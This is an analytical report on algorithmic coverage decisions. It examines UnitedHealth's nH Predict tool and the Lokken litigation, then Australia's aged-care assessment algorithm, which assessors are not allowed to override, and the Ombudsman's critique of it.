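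An insurer may also overturn a denial it thinks it could defend, to protect its ratings. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and KFF explains that losing there hurts the plan's star rating, which helps customers choose between plans. UnitedHealth received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals, or about 1,030, and upheld the denial in about three of them. Overturning nearly every appealed denial suggests a general practice of conceding, although the figures don't establish whether the reason is weak denials, late documents or concern about ratings.

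An insurer could lower its overturn rate without improving its decisions for most patients. The same UnitedHealthcare group considered using machine learning to flag cases similar to ones that patients had appealed. If the company then approved only the requests it expected someone to appeal if denied, it would have fewer denials overturned, but patients who do not appeal would gain nothing.

### The "90% error rate"

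Social media posts often state that UnitedHealth uses an AI with a 90% error rate. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered traces the number to the complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, the lawsuit that patients' families filed over nH Predict in November 2023. The complaint alleges that patients who challenged the denials at issue succeeded about 90% of the time, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

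The 90% figure is therefore an overturn rate alleged by one side in a lawsuit, not a comparison of the algorithm's forecasts with the days of care patients turned out to need. If 0.2% is the share of denials appealed, then out of 10,000 denials, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18. Because the other 9,980 were not appealed, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998.

The complaint's 0.2% is also far from the 18% that OIG found. The OIG figure covers admission requests from a single month, while the lawsuit centres on patients such as Gene Lokken, whose insurer stopped paying after about 19 days of rehabilitation. The complaint's figures may cover different decisions or different people from OIG's, so OIG's 95% does not confirm the complaint's 90%, even though the two are close.

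### Whose error does the 97% measure?

The 97% overturn rate for naviHealth's denials is also easy to mistake for an algorithm's error rate, because naviHealth makes nH Predict. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites the figure and then asks whether "the algorithm is broken" or working as designed. The figure would be nH Predict's error rate only if the denials it covers resulted from the software's output, and OIG did not record whether anyone ran nH Predict on a request.

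UnitedHealth has stated under oath that naviHealth staff stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the requests that OIG examined. Nobody has tested this account in court. If it is accurate, none of the naviHealth denials underlying the 97% figure involved a new nH Predict report.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing care stayed at about 13% after staff stopped running the algorithm's reports in May 2023. If the reports had caused a large share of those denials, the rate should have dropped unless something else pushed it up. A federal rule that limited insurers' use of their own coverage criteria took effect in January 2024 and should have lowered the rate further. This rough check doesn't rule out that the tool influenced denials, because physicians may have kept applying standards they had learned from its forecasts. But it gives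 no support to the idea that running the software kept the rate high.

Other contractors and the insurers' own staff also had high overturn rates. If patients appealed naviHealth's denials about as often as other denials, insurers must have reversed roughly 91% of the appealed denials that did not involve naviHealth. Most of what makes these denials so easy to overturn must therefore be common across the industry rather than specific to naviHealth's software.

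NaviHealth's higher denial rate is weak evidence of the algorithm's influence too, because the requests it received may have differed from those that others handled. According to LeadingAge, for-profit plans denied 13% of skilled nursing requests and non-profit plans denied 8%. NaviHealth works for UnitedHealthcare and has worked for Humana, both for-profit companies, so its 14% denial rate may partly reflect its clients' policies. It also denied more inpatient rehabilitation requests than its peers, although UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for those decisions, which is more consistent with NaviHealth being strict in general than with the algorithm making inaccurate predictions.

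The OIG figures count requests for admission and leave out decisions about when to end coverage, which nH Predict is most likely to affect, so none of this shows that the algorithm is harmless. An insurer could approve every admission, end coverage of every stay on the forecast day and still report a denial rate of zero. Dolores Millam's insurer, for example, paid for her to enter a nursing facility and stopped paying about two weeks later, but a count like OIG's would record her case as an approval.

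### Data that could isolate the tool's effect

Researchers would need records of individual stays to measure the forecast's effect on length of stay. Each record would have to include the number of days predicted at admission, any later revision, the date of each review, the last day the insurer paid for, and the reason payment ended. The patient's condition on the last paid day, and any death or return to hospital in the following weeks, would help show whether the stay ended too soon.

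One simple test would compare each patient's last covered day with the forecast. Of the 100 invented patients described earlier, who all had a forecast of 16.6 days, only about eight would naturally finish their care within a day of it. If payment ended in that window for 30 of the 100, the forecast would probably be influencing the decision. But the dates can also cluster for other reasons, such as weekly reviews or a copayment that begins on a fixed day, so researchers would also need to measure clustering among similar patients whose reviewers had no forecast.

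Finding those patients is difficult. Comparing insurers before and after they hired naviHealth would measure the effect of everything the company does, including its staff training and physician reviews. A better test would have the same coordinators review some stays with the forecast and some without it, chosen at random. Software updates might also help isolate the forecast's effect. If an update cut the forecast for one type of patient from 17 days to 14, and payment for those patients then ended three days sooner with no change in their health, the forecast would be the most likely cause.

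No published study has made these comparisons for nH Predict. The nearest research compares Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations cites several such studies, including one of hip fracture patients by Amit Kumar and colleagues in 2018. They found that Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care but did as well or better on measures such as returns to hospital, which suggests that some of the care they went without was unnecessary. However, these studies mostly use data from 2018 or earlier, before Optum bought naviHealth, and they compare whole insurance systems, which differ in many ways besides their software.

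In their July 2026 letter, Blumenthal and Hawley asked UnitedHealthcare for some of the missing information. For each year since 2023, they requested the number of end-of-coverage notices it gave to nursing facility patients, the average stay before a notice, and the share of appeals that succeeded. They also asked how many patients received another notice after winning an appeal, and how soon. The answers would provide the first official count of cases in which coverage ended during a stay, and would show how often patients like Gary Bent faced repeated denials. But the senators asked for yearly totals and averages, not for the number of days predicted for each patient. An average stay of 17 days before a notice, for example, would not show how many patients had a forecast of 17 days.

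## What have the courts decided, and what is still unproved?

UnitedHealth holds most of the records that could show how much nH Predict affects coverage, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to obtain them. Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, Humana in Kentucky and Cigna in California over the use of software in coverage decisions. In the Minnesota case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, judges have ruled on which claims may go ahead and which documents the company must hand over. As of 4 September 2026, they had not decided whether nH Predict took the place of a physician in denying anyone coverage.

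### The plaintiffs, and what UnitedHealth admits

The estates of Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, the two plaintiffs in the caption of *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Class Action Complaint* (2023), sued UnitedHealth Group on 14 November 2023. The amended complaint of April 2024 has eight named plaintiffs, according to the *Stipulation to Extend Deadline for Defendants to Answer the Amended Complaint* (2025). They want to represent other UnitedHealth members in a class action, but the court has not yet decided whether to allow it.

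Judge John Tunheim summarises the plaintiffs' allegations in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the treating doctor recommended, and that employees had to follow the algorithm's output or risk losing their jobs. They also allege that some patients got worse or died after losing coverage.

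UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), but it admits some dates and events. An answer responds to a complaint paragraph by paragraph, and plaintiffs generally do not have to prove what the defendant admits in it.

UnitedHealth admits that Lokken entered hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that he was receiving physical therapy in early July. It also admits that it did not cover his care after the denial. Carol Clemens learned on 28 December 2023 that her coverage in a nursing facility would end on 2 January. She had been there for about ten days. The company accepts that she later returned to hospital, but not that the denial caused her return.

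The dates in Frank Perry's case come closest to supporting the plaintiffs' account of repeated denials. He entered a nursing facility around 1 May 2023 and received a notice ending coverage on 10 May. That decision was reversed on 13 May, but UnitedHealth issued another notice on 15 May. Perry appealed the second notice twice and lost both times. The two-day gap shows that a successful appeal may bring little relief, although the failed appeals suggest that the second notice may have been justified.

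Darlene Buckner's case is different because the company denied her request to enter a facility in the first place. It did so on 15 November 2023, she appealed the next day, and she won on 18 November. If naviHealth had stopped running nH Predict on admission requests in May 2023, as its vice president Allysia Druga has sworn, the tool produced no new report for this decision. The plaintiffs would then need other evidence to connect the denial to the software.

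### Suing before the Medicare appeals were finished

Medicare normally requires patients to complete its four levels of appeal, ending with the Medicare Appeals Council, before going to court. This rule is known as exhaustion. None of the plaintiffs had completed all four levels, so UnitedHealth asked Tunheim to dismiss the case.

The plaintiffs replied that they were challenging how UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the denials themselves. On 13 February 2025, Tunheim ruled that the exhaustion rule still applied because their complaint arose from a refusal to pay for care. A court cannot waive the rule's requirement to submit a claim to the insurer, but all the plaintiffs had done so, and Tunheim waived the remaining requirements.

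Courts consider three things when deciding whether to waive exhaustion: whether the lawsuit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the lawsuit was not separate. He noted that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must satisfy all three, and that the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind him, had not settled the question.

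On harm, he reasoned that a patient who goes without care after her coverage ends may get worse, and that later repayment cannot undo the injury.

On futility, the judge relied on the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the final stages. Either practice could stop a patient from receiving the final decision she needed before suing. A patient who wins her last appeal gets her money, but no court then examines how the insurer made its decision.

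Because Tunheim was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he had to assume these allegations were true, so the waiver does not prove either practice. Perry's dates are consistent with the first practice. A judge had to order payment for Dolores Millam's care, which suggests that UnitedHealth did not always concede late appeals. The company still lists failure to exhaust among its defences and disputes the court's jurisdiction, so it may raise the issue again.

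### Why five claims fell and two survived

The original complaint contained seven claims, including fraud, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). Tunheim ruled on the amended complaint, which also contained seven claims, all under state law. He had to decide which of them the federal Medicare Act preempted, or displaced.

Before 2003, the Act's preemption clause displaced state rules that were inconsistent with federal standards. Congress broadened the clause that year, and federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans now displace state law even where there is no conflict, except for state laws on licensing and insurer solvency. In *Wehbi* (2021), the Eighth Circuit held that federal law preempts a state rule that regulates the same subject as a federal Medicare standard or frustrates that standard's purpose.

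Tunheim asked what a court would have to judge in order to decide each claim.

| Claim | What a court would have to judge | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Whether UnitedHealth followed its own plan documents | May proceed |
| Breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing | Whether UnitedHealth followed its own plan documents | May proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | Which medical payments the company owed | Dismissed |
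| Insurance bad faith | Whether the denials and the use of nH Predict were reasonable | Dismissed |
| Negligence per se, under Oregon law | Whether the company handled claims promptly and by reasonable standards | Dismissed |
| Unfair insurance practices, under Minnesota law | Whether the company handled claims promptly and by reasonable standards | Dismissed |
| Unfair competition, under California law | Whether the company handled claims promptly and by reasonable standards | Dismissed |

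Federal regulations cover which services a plan must pay for, how it makes coverage decisions and how quickly. A Minnesota jury deciding whether nH Predict was a reasonable way to judge a claim would therefore apply a state standard to a subject that federal standards govern.

States can sometimes add detail to a broad federal standard, but Tunheim found that they could not do so here. *Wehbi* had allowed it for pharmacy benefits, an area usually left to the states, where the federal wording was very general. By contrast, the Medicare Advantage rules already specify the medical evidence an insurer must consider, so a state law requiring "reasonable standards" would add little.

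The two contract claims survived because they rested on UnitedHealth's own promise. The company stated in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on the services a member receives, without mentioning artificial intelligence. To decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise, a court must compare the company's conduct with those documents, which Tunheim considered an ordinary contract question.

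The judge dismissed the other five claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring them again in his court. He ruled that these state laws cannot be used to decide whether UnitedHealth's conduct was reasonable or lawful, so the case may end without any ruling on whether it is reasonable to use a forecast to end a patient's coverage.

In March 2025 the company's lawyer, Pappas (2025), asked for permission to seek reconsideration or clarification. Tunheim refused to reconsider but confirmed that the plaintiffs may sue only over breaches of the plan documents' terms.

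### When does a physician make the decision?

UnitedHealth says the central question is whether it used nH Predict "in place of" physician medical directors to deny coverage. The company would struggle to show that it kept its promise if software had issued denials that no clinician reviewed, but it has sworn evidence that only physicians deny coverage. The harder question is what those physicians have to do for a denial to count as their decision.

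Suppose the software forecasts a 17-day stay, and three physicians each end a patient's coverage on day 17. Dr Adams reads the therapy notes and concludes her patient can manage safely at home. She has kept the promise in the contract, even if she has seen the forecast. Dr Brown signs a batch of denials without opening any of the files. It would be hard to call those his decisions, although his name is on every notice. Dr Clark reads the notes, cannot decide whether her patient still needs daily skilled care, and follows the forecast. Whether she has kept the promise depends on how a court interprets the contract.

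The rest of the sentence in the plan documents could help the plaintiffs. UnitedHealth promised decisions based on "the appropriateness of care and service and existence of coverage". On one reading, this only requires a physician or other clinician to make the decision, and Dr Clark would satisfy it. On another, it also limits the grounds for the decision, and how long other patients stayed is not a proper reason to end this patient's care. Dr Clark might not meet that requirement. Tunheim has not decided which reading is correct.

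UnitedHealth's best argument is that people can rely on a source of information and still make the decision themselves. Doctors use risk scores, laboratory reports and guidelines every day and remain responsible for what they decide. UnitedHealth did not promise that its physicians would work without software. Its promise also covers clinical staff, so it can point to the nurses and therapists who review each stay.

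But UnitedHealth's position has not always been clear. According to Tunheim's opinion, the company denied "any use of nH Predict" in July 2024. In 2026 Druga described how care coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and choose review dates. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier denial was only about coverage decisions, which it may have been.

The plaintiffs' best argument is that promising a clinician's decision means little if the outcome is effectively fixed before the physician sees the file. Evidence that managers judged coordinators on a target of staying within 1% of the forecast supports this argument, because it suggests that the company wanted a particular result from the staff who prepare the cases. It does not prove what happened in a given denial, because a physician could have carefully read a file prepared by a coordinator under pressure and correctly found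 that the patient no longer qualified.

Whether UnitedHealth broke its contract is also a separate question from whether the forecast was advisory or binding. If coordinators could not safely depart from the forecast, it was binding on them, but UnitedHealth could still have kept its promise if its physicians then judged every denial independently. UnitedHealth may also have broken the promise while using a formally advisory tool, if a physician was free to reject the forecast but never looked at anything else.

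### What the company must hand over

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery, the exchange of evidence, into two stages. The first would have covered only whether nH Predict replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The company could then have sought judgment before producing records about anyone else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because she found the facts and legal issues too closely connected to separate.

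The two sides still disagreed about which documents mattered. On 9 March 2026, Elkins granted part of the plaintiffs' request (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents analysing nH Predict, its design goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians; the names of the people who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
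| Reviews of care | Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017 | Policies for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals |
| Money | Documents about buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and about projected savings on those claims | General figures for revenue, profit and company value |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
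| Oversight | The AI Review Board's records on nH Predict and its members' names; documents on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

UnitedHealth wanted the document search to start at 1 July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins set an earlier start date so that the plaintiffs could see whether policies, incentives and denials changed with the tool's introduction. She cited the Senate report on rising denial rates to explain why the earlier documents were relevant, but she did not find that the algorithm had caused the rise.

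If a design document among these records showed that the tool was meant to replace physicians' judgement about when a stay should end, it would badly damage the company's account, but it would not prove what a particular physician did years later. The AI Review Board's records might show whether the company's own reviewers believed that staff could freely depart from the forecast, and what evidence they had for that belief.

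Witnesses may give more useful evidence about individual denials. UnitedHealth must supply contact details for the medical directors and coordinators involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. The plaintiffs can then ask a medical director whether she saw the forecast, how long she spent on the file and what happened when she approved more days than the forecast predicted.

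Because of the limits on discovery, the plaintiffs will not have the data and source code they need to rerun the model or check whether it underestimates stays for particular groups of patients. This may not matter much to the contract claims, which depend on whether the forecast replaced the physician rather than on how accurate it was. It matters much more to patients and hospitals that want to know whether the forecasts are accurate.

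Elkins excluded rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals because Druga had sworn that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for them and the plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. This is one of the few factual points on which a judge in the case has accepted the company's evidence. But Elkins did so only to decide what UnitedHealth had to produce, and nobody had yet questioned Druga about the declaration.

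UnitedHealth at first had 21 days to comply. Its lawyers said they needed longer because of the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years, and Elkins gave them until 29 April (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*). The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, calls the March order a sign that such litigation is gaining traction. The order gives the plaintiffs access to more evidence, but that evidence could end up helping UnitedHealth's defence.

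### The dispute over damages

To win damages, the plaintiffs must show what the alleged breach cost them. They could count what patients paid for care after UnitedHealth stopped covering it. They could also argue that every member overpaid for insurance, because UnitedHealth charged for a review by clinicians and did not provide it. The second approach suits a class action because the plaintiffs would not have to show that each denial was medically wrong.

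It also gave UnitedHealth a new defence, the filed rate doctrine, which the company asked to add on 10 August 2026. The doctrine stops people from using a private lawsuit to challenge a price that a regulator has approved. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS each year with their projected costs and premiums, and CMS approves or rejects them. If CMS approved a premium of $50 a month, and the plaintiffs argued that it would have approved only $40 had it known how the insurer used nH Predict, the doctrine could bar them from recovering the $10 difference.

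UnitedHealth said that the plaintiffs first revealed such a theory on 30 April, when they suggested that its bids had misled CMS about how much care members would use. Simeon Morbey and colleagues replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that their clients had claimed since 2023 that they overpaid, so the company should have raised the defence earlier. They also argued that the remaining claims concern UnitedHealth's failure to provide the review process it had promised, and that it is still in dispute whether such claims attack a price approved by CMS. They cited a 2023 decision in another insurance case, in which the Minnesota court did not apply the doctrine to practices the insurer had not disclosed to its regulator.

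Elkins granted UnitedHealth's request at a hearing on 1 September, and the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) states that no written order will follow. UnitedHealth filed its amended answer three days later. The ruling allows the company to raise the defence, but the court has not decided whether the doctrine applies to these claims.

Some plaintiffs face a more basic difficulty over premiums. Glennette Kell alleges in her complaint that her premium was $130 a month, but UnitedHealth says her plan charged none. If the company is right, Kell would struggle to show that she overpaid for premiums, although she could still have lost money by paying for care herself.

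When the company filed its August motion, neither side had taken a deposition or submitted an expert report. Fact discovery had about nine months left, and trial was more than 18 months away. Elkins has since given the plaintiffs until 14 October 2026 to disclose their experts.

As of the amended answer on 4 September, the court had not ruled on class certification or summary judgment. The plaintiffs' motion to certify a class was due on 31 December 2026, but Elkins had asked both sides to propose changes to the remaining deadlines. UnitedHealth argues that the patients' circumstances differ too much for a class action. The plaintiffs can respond that the company made them all the same promise and used the same tool, but they will need evidence that it used the tool similarly in their cases.

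### The Humana and Cigna cases

*Barrows v. Humana*, in federal court in Kentucky, concerns the same tool. According to the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Humana asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the patients had not exhausted their Medicare appeals, had sued the wrong defendant and had brought claims that federal law preempts. UnitedHealth had also argued that its members should have sued the government, but Tunheim rejected this because a private company running a Medicare plan can be sued in federal court.

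In August 2025 the Kentucky judge let some claims against Humana continue. The legal news service Mealey's (2025) reports in *Judge* that those claims largely concern whether the insurance contract permits artificial intelligence in claims review, not whether Medicare owed the patients particular benefits. Two federal trial judges have now let contract claims over nH Predict proceed for similar reasons. Their agreement makes the legal theory more credible, but neither ruling binds other courts or establishes how Humana or UnitedHealth used the tool.

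*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in federal court in California, involves different software. The plaintiffs allege that a program called PxDx flagged claims for denial and that Cigna's physicians then signed off on them in bulk. An undated list of cases from Georgetown Law, *declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices*, gives the status of this case, *Lokken*, and *Barrows* as "Briefing is ongoing", so it does not show how far the Cigna case has progressed. The list classes *Lokken* and *Barrows* as Medicare Advantage cases but not the Cigna case, which suggests that the Medicare preemption clause is not an obstacle to the Cigna case.

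The alleged practice at Cigna resembles Dr Brown's batch of denials. A physician signed the denials, and the dispute is about whether the physician used any judgement. Computer logs could provide strong evidence, since a physician who signed 50 denials in a minute could not have read 50 medical files. The nH Predict cases are harder to prove this way. A medical director might spend twenty minutes on a file and still rely on the forecast to decide a close case, and a log of her time would look the same as that of a colleague who ignored the forecast.

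## What happens when the rules forbid clinicians to change the result?

Since 1 November 2025, Australian law has barred assessors from overriding the algorithm that sets an older person's level of funded home care. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form with a scoring algorithm. The official who then makes the decision must adopt the level the algorithm produces, even if she thinks it is wrong.

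### From an interview to one of eight levels

The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as cleaning, gardening and physiotherapy so that older people can stay out of nursing homes. The government hires outside organisations to assess applicants, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *aged care single assessment system*. Officials told a Senate inquiry in 2026 that an interview can last up to three hours if the person's needs are complex, and that about 24% of assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

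The assessor asks about the person's physical, mental and social needs. If the answers warrant it, she also gives one or more of 11 established clinical tests. The tests used in an early trial included a mobility index, several tests of memory and thinking, and scales for depression and incontinence.

The algorithm then works through three layers, according to papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information. The first is what the person can do without help. The second is how well her needs are already being met. The third is "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of people with similar abilities and similar help. For example, if a widow cannot shower alone but her daughter comes every morning to help, the second layer should treat that need as largely met. Serious memory loss might count as a compounding factor.

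The algorithm may classify the widow as ineligible for continuing home support, place her in the separate Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or assign her one of eight Support at Home levels. These levels are worth from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A person placed one level too low loses between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, or roughly A$100 to A$385 a week.

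A second algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits for the money. For someone whose condition is getting worse, a low priority can do as much damage as a low level of help. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

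### A score of need, not a forecast

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department insists the tool is a rules-based classification algorithm and not artificial intelligence. This fairly describes the first two layers, which the Aged Care Rules 2025 set out. But in an internal email of October 2025, an official explained that the third layer consists of regression equations, which the Rules omit. These equations weight each factor using statistical estimates from data, although the finished formula still gives the same level whenever the answers are the same.

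The tool relies on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, given their answers, rather than on a model trained on outcomes. Its developers could have recorded what care a large group of people received, followed how they fared, and worked out which level of support kept similar people well. The Hindustan Times article calls this the gold standard and finds no public evidence that anyone did it. Researchers can compare an nH Predict forecast of 17 days with what happens by day 17, but a level 4 classification has no set date on which they can check it. Errors are easy to miss unless someone follows the people afterwards.

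The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing often cites the amount of data behind the algorithm. In a three-month trial that began in April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data, and its report is among the papers the department released. Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed the depression scale or any given incontinence scale, probably because few people met the criteria for those tests. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important, so there is less data on memory and thinking than the total number of assessments suggests.

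Taylor Fry also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it affected funding. Its reviewers did not examine whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. They treated the possibility that a person would keep the final say as an important limit on their opinion, so their review gives little support to the arrangement the government eventually chose.

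A fixed formula can also place the same person in different levels, because two assessors will not always record the same answers. Suppose each level is ten points wide, and a person's scores on repeated assessments form a bell curve around their usual score with a standard deviation of two points. About 16 people in 100 would then be placed in the wrong level on any one assessment, most of them people whose usual score is close to a boundary. These figures are invented, and the real tool may be more or less reliable.

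### Who makes the decision?

The Aged Care Act 2024 gives the decision to an assessment delegate, not to the algorithm. The delegate approves access to services under section 65 and sets the level under section 78. But section 78 requires the delegate to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department interprets section 81-10 of those Rules as forbidding a continuing level different from the algorithm's.

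At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what purpose the delegate served if she could not override the tool. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the form properly. On her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the entries describe the person accurately, which leaves the delegate no say in how much help the person gets.

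The algorithm does not use some of that description. Assessors can type notes in free-text fields, which Atkinson said help them write the person's support plan once they know the funding level. Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease walks well on the morning of the visit but often falls in the evening. If no scored question covers the evening falls, his assessor can describe them in her notes and plan his help around them, but she has to work within a budget that does not account for them.

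### How the override disappeared

Atkinson told the inquiry that a person could override the tool in 2022, when Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors practised on actors playing older people. Her colleague Greg Pugh said the government decided to remove the override. The Medical Republic reports that this happened in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before Support at Home began.

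Assessors received clear instructions much later. On 14 October 2025, officials at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing were still circulating notes on when an override was allowed. The department planned to release a revised assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the launch. The new edition limited overrides to residential care and short-term programmes, such as restorative and end-of-life care. An assessor who recommended continuing help at home had to accept the level the algorithm assigned.

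Officials presented the new limits as a clarification in their talking points for assessment organisations. They also prepared an answer in case someone asked how the department knew the algorithm would be right once assessors could no longer use clinical judgement. The answer cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the 11 clinical tests, but no comparison of the algorithm's levels with the care people turned out to need.

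The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases, and they must give a reason when they use it. The department planned to monitor overrides from the first day and to raise improper ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at the start. It made no exception for First Nations people and instead told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests for them.

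Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

### The department's case for a fixed result

Pugh told the inquiry that the old system had not been working. Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar needs received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved 20% to 25% of the old Home Care packages at level 4, the highest of four levels, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also said that some people received more funding than they needed and that A$4 billion in unspent funds had built up.

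The gap between 25% and 60% is large enough to justify concern, but some of it may have been appropriate. People who are frailer or have less family nearby should receive more high-level packages. Money can also go unspent because there are too few workers to hire. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has blamed limited provider capacity for underspending on aged care, according to Head Topics.

The department also argues that assessors still shape the result through what they enter. For example, two people who say they can cook may differ greatly in how safely they do it, and a skilled assessor will notice. In Pugh's words, the tool is "only as strong as the information entered into it". This is reasonable, but the quality of assessors' work now matters more than it did when someone could correct the result afterwards. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies,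 found that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts or checked that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded in his report of 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He accepted that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). But he found that the department had not understood the legal framework it was meant to create, and might still not understand key parts of the one it did create, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. This criticism is more plausible because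 the department's own papers show that its staff were still working out the limits of the override about two weeks before the launch.

Anderson also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries lead to a result. He concluded that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier government scheme whose automated system miscalculated people's debts. One was for a way to seek review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

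He said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, the official who wrote about the regression equations had told colleagues that it was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because the calculation was not too complex to follow but the department had not published all of it. The department released information on the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether experts could use it to reproduce an assessment result.

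On consultation, Anderson found that the department's statements about past trials gave the impression that they concerned the current tool, when they concerned earlier versions and earlier legislation. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had already admitted that nobody was consulted on the final algorithm. In response to Anderson, the department pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed later changes to the algorithm. Those changes may have improved it, but they also mean that the 22,000 trial assessments did not test the version now in use.

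The evidence on outcomes is more limited than some headlines imply. Anderson said many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate, Orange City Life reports. But according to EconoTimes, his investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often people received the wrong one. Complaints can show that serious errors occur, and several people have described steep drops in support. *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, a petition, says the petitioner's partner, who has a brain tumour, moved from level 3 of the old four-level system to level 3 of the new eight-level system and can no longer afford physiotherapy. Such accounts cannot show whether the algorithm makes more mistakes than the assessors whose judgement it replaced.

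The most far-reaching of Anderson's ten recommendations is that Parliament should let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the law on needs assessments and of the rules behind the algorithm, an independent clinical evaluation, stronger audits and better explanations of how to seek a review. The department "noted" the recommendation on overrides but did not commit to it, and pointed to its own narrower process for complex cases.

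### How a person can get a different result

By the time Anderson reported, the department had added some ways to change a result without letting anyone at the assessment override the algorithm.

| Route | Who starts it | What it can change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment before the decision | The delegate, who returns the form to the assessor | Entries in the form, after which the algorithm produces a new result | From 29 June 2026 |
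| Correction after the decision | The delegate, within 42 days | An error in the original assessment | In the department's guidance for the launch |
| Internal review | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days of receiving the decision | The classification decision | In the department's guidance for the launch |
| Referral to the department | The assessor | A result the assessor considers wrong | Announced in July 2026 |
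| Human override | An assessor or delegate | The level itself | Requires a change in the law |

Internal reviews have produced few changes so far. Pugh told the Senate inquiry that the department had registered about 800 requests for review since 1 November 2025. It had finalised 181 and reached a different decision in 24 (13%). More than 600 people were still waiting. Officials could not tell the senators how often delegates had questioned the algorithm's results.

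Like the American overturn rates, the 13% is not an error rate. The Australian figure has a further problem because an internal reviewer presumably has to apply the same Rules as the delegate. She can notice that the assessor recorded the wrong answer about bathing, but if every answer is correct and the formula still gives too little, she has to reach the same level. The other 157 decisions may therefore have applied the formula correctly without giving people the help they needed.

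Until June, assessors could not edit a completed assessment even if they found a mistake, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Now the delegate can return it for editing and see both the original and revised results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called this a "potential workaround" that saved the department from admitting a problem.

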